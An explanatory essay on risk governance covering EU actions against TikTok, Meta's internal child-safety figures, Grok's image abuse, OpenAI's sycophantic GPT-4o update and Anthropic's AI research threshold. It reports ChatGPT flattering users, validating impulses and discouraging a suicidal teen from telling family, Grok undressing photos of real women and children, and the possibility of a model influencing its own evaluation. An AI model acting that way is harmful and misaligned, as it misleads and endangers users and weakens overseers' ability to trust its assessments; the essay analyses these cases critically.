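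The Commission's proposed changes would affect the core of the product. They include disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. There is a reasonable case for TikTok's side, since people also spend hours on things they enjoy, and heavy use at night does not by itself prove harm. But that is a reason to study the indicator, which the Commission said TikTok had ignored.

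In July the European Commission added preliminary findings about minors' accounts. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' own videos to other users and to restrict by default who can see them. On 6 November it addressed the effect that TikTok calls "concentrated content" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. It again objected to both TikTok's assessment and its safeguards.

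All three sets of findings were still preliminary that month. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

### What American lawsuits brought out

An internal TikTok study found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. These are among the many internal figures that Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compare with the risk assessments that TikTok and Meta had published in Europe. They took the figures from American lawsuits, in which the other side can demand a company's documents.

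The material needs some care because most of it comes from filings by the plaintiffs and their experts, and the companies say they have not had a full chance to present their own evidence. Many of the figures are undated, describe American users or predate newer safety features, and some are hard to interpret. According to one document, 10 million people used TikTok for more than six hours a day, which the company labelled "Objective harmful usage" and placed at the 99th percentile. Chapman and Steinberg presume that these were American minors, but if 10 million people are 1% of users, TikTok had about a billion users, so the figure is probably worldwide.

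In Europe, TikTok reported that 2.6 million users had filtered out particular keywords or hashtags, but not how many had tried to or whether the filters helped. Its internal documents show that it knew the adoption rate of each screen-time tool. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77–91% of users had the daily time reminder, which TikTok had switched on by default. Users had to turn on screen breaks and sleep reminders themselves, and only about 1.5% used screen breaks and 0.7–1.8% used sleep reminders. In another study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that suggested taking a break.

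TikTok also limited how much its screen-time tools could reduce use. Its global head of research and development wrote that the company could "accept a 5% drop in stay time" among groups such as minors and excessive users. For someone who spends six hours a day on the app, 5% is 18 minutes. Staff treated this figure as a guardrail, and one of them noted that a larger drop might reduce advertising revenue. A tool that cut use by more than 5% would therefore have failed the test, even though, unlike the changes covered by Meta's revenue guardrail, these tools were meant to help people spend less time on the app.

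The limit may not have been rigid. One of the plaintiffs' experts reports that in tests the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Users whom TikTok believed to be under 15 averaged about 104 minutes a day, so a 10-minute cut would be nearly 10% of their use. The figures may describe different groups, though, and even a 10% cut leaves a heavy user with a lot of screen time.

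TikTok had at least identified its heaviest users, so it could have aimed stronger tools at them alone. If the average person spends an hour and a half a day on the app and 1% of users spend six hours, that 1% accounts for 4% of all viewing time. Bringing these users down to the average would reduce total viewing time by 3%, while cutting their time by the 5% TikTok was willing to accept would reduce it by 0.2%. The actual reductions would be somewhat larger, because some people spend more than six hours. A much more effective tool for this group would still have left TikTok with nearly all of its business, although many less extreme users may need help too.

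The documents about Meta show a similar gap between what it published and what it knew. In March 2026 New Mexico won a verdict against Meta in a case about child safety on its platforms. The verdict matters partly because a trial lets a company answer the evidence, and Meta has had less opportunity to do that with documents from cases still in progress. The comparison by Chapman and Steinberg appeared a month earlier and draws mainly on separate cases in California, so the verdict does not confirm their figures. But the subject of the New Mexico case overlaps closely with a risk Meta had described in general terms in Europe.

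Meta acknowledged in its European assessments that the features recommending accounts to follow could "connect bad actors to minors", and said it used special tools to identify suspicious people. It did not say how often such recommendations happened, although it had figures. Internal statistics cited by the plaintiffs indicate that during three months of 2023, Instagram recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors, and that 22% of the recommendations led to a request to follow. According to an internal report on Facebook, its "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules.

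Meta had also considered making teenagers' accounts more private by default, and staff warned of "friending losses" and "engagement declines". It has since adopted more private settings for users under 16, so it eventually accepted at least some of those losses. Its risk assessments do not show that the company had weighed child safety against growth, or how much growth it expected to lose.

Some omissions concern whole features. Meta's assessments do not focus on whether notifications encourage excessive use. Yet according to an internal presentation, notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' Instagram sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Before launching an optional tool for taking breaks, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it and that it would have no effect on time spent or revenue. In the end, 0.4% turned it on. Meta did not cite this tool as a safeguard in its European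 reports. It did cite its parental supervision tools, without mentioning that only 0.38% of young American Instagram users were enrolled in them in March 2025.

The companies could easily have included many of these measurements in their assessments, because staff had already collected them, but the ratings would then have been harder to defend. Lawsuits don't depend on the companies' willingness to include the measurements, but they are slow and address only the harms that someone sues over.

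### Grok and the duty to assess before launch

X is owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also makes the chatbot Grok. Users can open Grok from a tab on X, address it in public posts and share the images it generates. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to alter photographs of real women and children, including by undressing them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

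On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including the spread of illegal content and harm related to gender-based violence. It is also examining whether X carried out a separate assessment and sent it to the Commission before adding Grok's functions to the platform. If the Commission proves these failures, X will have breached Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Digital Services Act, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

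None of the three annual assessments that X has published mentions Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle. X assessed the spread of child sexual abuse material in general and called it a "highly adversarial area", but concluded that its controls were managing the risk and classed it as low. Its discussion of protecting minors mostly concerned age checks and children's access to the platform. Those measures do little for a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else has uploaded.

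X may argue that Grok is a separate service outside the assessment. Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between them, concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to cover. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, agrees that users experience the two as one product. It also quotes Musk's announcement that the companies would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". These findings make it hard to accept that Grok is separate, at least for the images that people created and posted on X itself. If Vergnolle is right, X's assessments had the same kind of gap in scope as TD Bank's monitoring system.

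The harder legal question is what X should have known beforehand. A company must assess a feature before launch only if the feature is likely to have a critical impact, and the company makes that judgement first. If it decides that a feature is minor, it does no assessment and is unlikely to discover if it was wrong. A critical impact seems easy to foresee from an image generator that works on photographs of real people and can publish the results to a huge audience. With a less obvious feature, regulators might struggle to show, without relying on hindsight, that the company should have foreseen the harm.

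In its most recent assessment, X (2025) maintained that its measures addressed the risks listed in Article 34 and were "proportional to X's capacity", while avoiding unnecessary restrictions on the service. But X partly chooses its own capacity. Vergnolle reports that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. Vergnolle attributes the missing safeguards to a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. That is plausible, but no published document shows X weighing safeguards for Grok against revenue, as Meta's and TikTok's staff did for their own products.

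The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and it applies whether or not a company considers its product risky.

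## ChatGPT's flattering update and its heavy users

A social network keeps people's attention by choosing which posts to show them, while a chatbot's developer can train it to write what users like to hear. OpenAI went too far with this in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, and it withdrew the update within days.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and some immediately complained that it was showering them with unearned praise. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had finished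 releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that win approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them rather than by giving better answers. Flattery is the mildest form, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

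### How ratings reward agreement

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

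The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. The signal was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people click the buttons soon after reading the answer. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up immediately, and may take a year to find out that the plan was bad. OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

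An invented example shows how a modest change in the scoring can tip a model into flattery. Suppose the training system compares a candid answer about a weak business plan with a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal, which stands for accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

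0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is above one third. Now suppose that *w* starts at 0.2 and that two separate changes each add 0.1. A developer who tests either change alone will still see the candid answer win. With both changes *w* is 0.4, and training favours flattery.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

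### The tests before the launch

OpenAI's quantitative checks favoured release. The update did generally well in offline tests, in which OpenAI runs a new model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and also looks at its personality. Users also liked it in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it, so a model that had learned to flatter users would score well by flattering them.

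The evidence against the update came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to the post-mortem, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch harder to defend.

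OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a launch. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither had led to a test that new models had to pass. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, rather than ordinary users asking for an opinion on, for example, a business plan. OpenAI did test for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. It could have had a flattery test by then, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

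Managers therefore had favourable numbers but an unfavourable impression from testers, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, because a company that let any tester's unease stop a launch would launch very little. However, OpenAI had no numbers against the update because of what it had chosen to measure.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish known limitations with each update. These are good changes that address the failure directly, but OpenAI still chooses the tests and decides whether a model has passed.

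OpenAI chose to restore a version from March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. But that version had also improved the model's maths, science and coding, and OpenAI could not quickly remove the flattery without losing those gains, which it wanted to keep.

### Return visits and growth targets

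The post-mortems mention that A/B tests measure "usage patterns" but don't report those patterns for this update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the flattering version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, users' return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

A rising return rate, like a pharmacy's growing orders, can reflect either benefit or harm. People go back to a chatbot that solves their problems, and also to one that keeps telling them they are right. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks the return rate because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", and that OpenAI aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals". Most visits probably do reflect usefulness, but the return rate alone cannot distinguish them from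 visits driven by flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test that could.

Nothing in the reporting shows that anyone at OpenAI knowingly accepted harm to users in exchange for growth. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, which is some evidence against that, although it did so after loud public complaints, and the users in the A/B test had not complained. It seems more likely that the company took the rate at which users came back as evidence that the product was good.

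The commercial cost of a less flattering chatbot became clearer later that year. In August OpenAI made its default model GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional ideas more. Some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October Turley told all staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

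That same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky". Giving adults this choice is reasonable, but the people who most want a friendlier chatbot may include some of those most likely to depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

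### What OpenAI knew about heavy users

Some OpenAI employees had worried about dependence on chatbots since 2020, when the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Many customers fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

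The company first studied its users' emotional attachment in 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed those people about how the conversations had made them feel, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. They also recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The researchers found that ChatGPT's new, more human voice did not affect people's wellbeing. The people who used ChatGPT the most fared worst on average, on measures that included loneliness.

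The researchers did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT a lot or a little, so they cannot tell whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people talked to it more. Both could be true, with lonely people turning to the chatbot and then seeing less of their friends.

The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The colleagues' criticism of the study was reasonable, but a reminder takes little work to build and does little harm if it is unnecessary, so weak evidence should have been enough to try one. But the delay may not have mattered much, since TikTok showed its users videos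 about taking a break and most skipped them within five seconds.

OpenAI published the study in March 2025. That month, Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company could not tell how common such cases were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

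### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users have such conversations. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the three groups together would count them more than once.

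The estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. If 100 out of 100,000 users are at risk, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else, about 100 of the roughly 190 people it flags will not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its numbers may change a great deal as its methods improve. A detector can also miss people who never say anything explicit. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

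Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In any group of 800 million people, many will have suicidal thoughts in a given week, and some will tell a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell or nobody else is awake. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version.

OpenAI's A/B tests provide almost exactly this comparison, if they assign versions at random. Suppose a flattering version raises the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

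*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the average of the two shares and *d* is the difference between them. This gives about 290,000 people per group, so the whole test would need little more than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a warmer chatbot might lead people to reveal more distress without causing any. It would be wrong to expose people to a version that the company already suspected was harmful, but OpenAI could check for distress in tests it was running anyway.

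OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the October estimates itself, whereas comparable figures about TikTok and Instagram came out through lawsuits. The estimates also matter regardless of what caused the distress, because if a million people a week mention suicide to a product, its answers should be good.

By OpenAI's own measures, ChatGPT's answers improved. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote the definitions of good behaviour, trained the model to follow them and chose the test conversations. It also recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another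 only 71–77% of the time.

Outside tests also found progress. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but could not notice a harmful pattern building up over a long conversation. Wong said OpenAI had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT laboratory that worked on the earlier study found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to users' feelings of being addicted to chatbots.

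The A/B test of April 2025 suggests that flattery itself may create dependence, since it apparently showed that people came back more often to a more flattering chatbot. But the test was short and OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra visits came from people who found the new version more useful or from people who were starting to rely on it too much.

### Persuasion leaves the safety framework

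Ten days before the flattering update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its frontier safety framework. The first version had included it alongside abilities such as helping with biological weapons. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only dangers that could cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions. The harm must also be new, measurable and plausible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

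OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions across society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, investigations of misuse, and limits on using its products for political campaigns. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe offered a similar interpretation to Fortune (2025). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become one of the framework's "research categories", which cover dangers that OpenAI still needs to understand better.

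There is a good case for keeping a framework about catastrophes short, and no published evidence suggests that revenue influenced this decision. The old category concerned a model's power to change people's minds, so it probably would not have applied to the April update either, because the flattering version mostly agreed with what users already thought.

However, the definition of severe harm fits a sudden attack better than a small effect on a very large number of people. If a chatbot made matters gravely worse for one in 500 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, it would gravely harm 2,400 people. Nobody knows whether the true number is close to that, and a company can find out only by measuring it. The framework requires measurement before release for the dangers it covers, but OpenAI took on a similar duty for flattery only after the update had failed.

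### Lawsuits and later safeguards

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis hotline to him but had also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began in September to send some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason longer before answering, which it said follow safety rules more consistently. It also added break reminders and alerts for parents, and in August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

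Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October. The eight states accuse the company of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT is safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to raise engagement and make users dependent. The post-mortems support part of this argument by confirming that OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and released it despite testers' doubts. They do not show that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users, and the company's own rules discouraged flattery.

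Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate ChatGPT's teenage version. But it reports that Common Sense Media found in October that some of that version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they do.

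A San Francisco judge is coordinating 33 private lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical discussions to deepen his engagement. No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, retiring GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

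Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would exempt the company from strict product liability. If the court decides it is a product, families could win by proving that a defective design caused the harm, without also proving that OpenAI was careless.

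## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a threshold for the ability to do AI research, one of the most valuable skills a model could have. By February 2026, most of the tests for that skill had become too easy for its newest model, and the company had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### Why a good researcher is a danger sign

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. In early 2026 it contained a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model would have to manage long, loosely defined projects, not just do most of the researcher's short tasks.

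A model that could automate AI research would help Anthropic build the next one, and customers would pay for the same programming skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two reasons the company also considered this ability dangerous. AI progress might outpace Anthropic's methods of assessing and reducing risk. Skill at AI research might also be an early sign that models could do research in other fields and act independently, which would be dangerous if a model had harmful goals or if a few people controlled a great deal of computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gives the example of an authoritarian government that turns a growing lead in AI into a lead in weapons and surveillance.

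Crossing AI R&D-4 would have placed little burden on Anthropic at first. The policy required a level of security that the company already had, plus a written argument that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, would have been more demanding. A model would cross it by dramatically speeding up AI progress, and Anthropic would then need at least enough security to stop foreign governments from stealing the model. The company had not yet worked out the other safeguards in detail.

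### The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One internal team tested its research abilities and wrote up the results, and another criticised the write-up. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

The tests could show that a model was not as good as a junior researcher, but they could not confirm that it was. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test it had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 managed 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, where the test's threshold was fourfold. On a set of scaled-down research projects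 it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.6 would have shown that it had not reached the threshold for automated AI research.

The model still failed a few tests. On a test of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, it passed 66% of the complex cases, short of the 90% required. But Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence. The 427-fold speedup was especially awkward because a different scaffold, the software surrounding the model, had more than doubled the model's performance, which suggested that the scaffold was limiting it.

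Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to, since several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as zero out of 16.

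Other evidence supported that result. Staff said the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. In Anthropic's records of internal use, it also failed at many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. But the respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

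Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure jobs, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. That is a fair reason, since the threshold concerns entry-level research of every kind. But as Anthropic acknowledged, people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

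Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called its case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it was in "a gray zone". It thought models would very probably be able to cross the threshold soon. As it had promised with the previous model, it also published a Sabotage Risk Report, which made the argument about harmful goals that the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. METR (2026), the non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an unredacted version. Because Anthropic took this precaution, deciding that the model had crossed the threshold would have changed very little in practice, so it is hard to argue that the company decided otherwise to avoid the burden of the safeguards.

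Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could in principle use such access to influence its own assessment, though the company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

In the Risk Report later that month, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far from" fully automating research in important fields. This is consistent with the "gray zone", because doing all the research in a field is much harder than replacing a junior colleague, but the report's main evidence was still the survey.

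### METR's review of the survey

In May 2026 METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, which were not public. According to the review, the lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would have chosen the same answer as 16 people who put the chance at 1%. The survey therefore could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write down any percentage.

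The wording may also have encouraged staff to rule the threshold out. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the level of safeguards above the one Anthropic was using, and in the first line Anthropic told staff that it would use their answers in "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor problem. It did not think it was inappropriate to tell staff the survey's purpose, but thought more neutral wording would be better.

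METR also classed the follow-up conversations as a minor problem. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although METR, which saw only summaries, had no reason to think the pressure was strong. The 11 people who said no had no follow-up conversations, so nobody would have found out if any of them had misunderstood the question, and the second round could only reduce the number of yeses. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the pollution readings, whether those readings were high or low.

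One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted this as a no. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the accurate result was 15 noes and one missing answer. METR called the miscount a significant issue. It also wrote a second version of its review without this criticism, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

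Even 15 noes out of 15 would leave considerable doubt. If a share *q* of Anthropic's technical staff would say yes, the chance that 15 people picked at random would all say no is (1 − *q*)^15. This chance is 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

At 95% confidence, the survey result is therefore consistent with up to 18% of staff thinking the model could probably replace a junior researcher. If the missing answer was a yes, the limit rises to about 26%. Anthropic did not pick its respondents at random, so neither limit strictly applies, and the real uncertainty is probably greater. Staff could also agree with one another and be wrong. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

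METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had looked for the wrong thing. AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still decided the overall direction of the research. That could speed up AI progress enormously without being full automation. The Risk Report did estimate the pace of progress, which Anthropic thought had been fairly steady over the past year, but the company had low confidence in that estimate.

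METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's own tests supported this conclusion, and in months of public use there had been no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. But METR found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found useful but still insufficient.

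Anthropic was probably right about the model, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR, such as months of safe use, did not exist when the company decided to release it. By the time METR reached its conclusion, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected organisations. METR's conclusion did not cover that model.

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for the review. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, though METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto publication, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It removed nothing and did not use the veto. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. An unused veto can still influence reviewers, but METR's blunt verdict suggests that this one had little effect. METR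 wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### The end of the unilateral pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment in Anthropic's original policy: if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, the company would pause development and deployment until the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version without this commitment.

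Anthropic's main reason for the change, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

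This resembles the oil companies' argument that rivals would replace any fuel they did not sell, and it is probably partly right for the same reason. A pause by one developer achieves less if others catch up quickly, and could do harm if they are less careful. It would still achieve something if rivals were slow to catch up, or if it persuaded some of them to pause too. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of either effect.

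Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the argument. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business plans. Anthropic's defence is that it had always called the policy a "living document". The wording supports this defence, but a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and a company that can withdraw the promise at that point has committed to little.

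The new policy contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. A delay would cost Anthropic least in these situations, because no careless rival would be there to take its customers. It makes no promise to delay if it is level with a careless rival. The company also decides for itself which situation it is in, though it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

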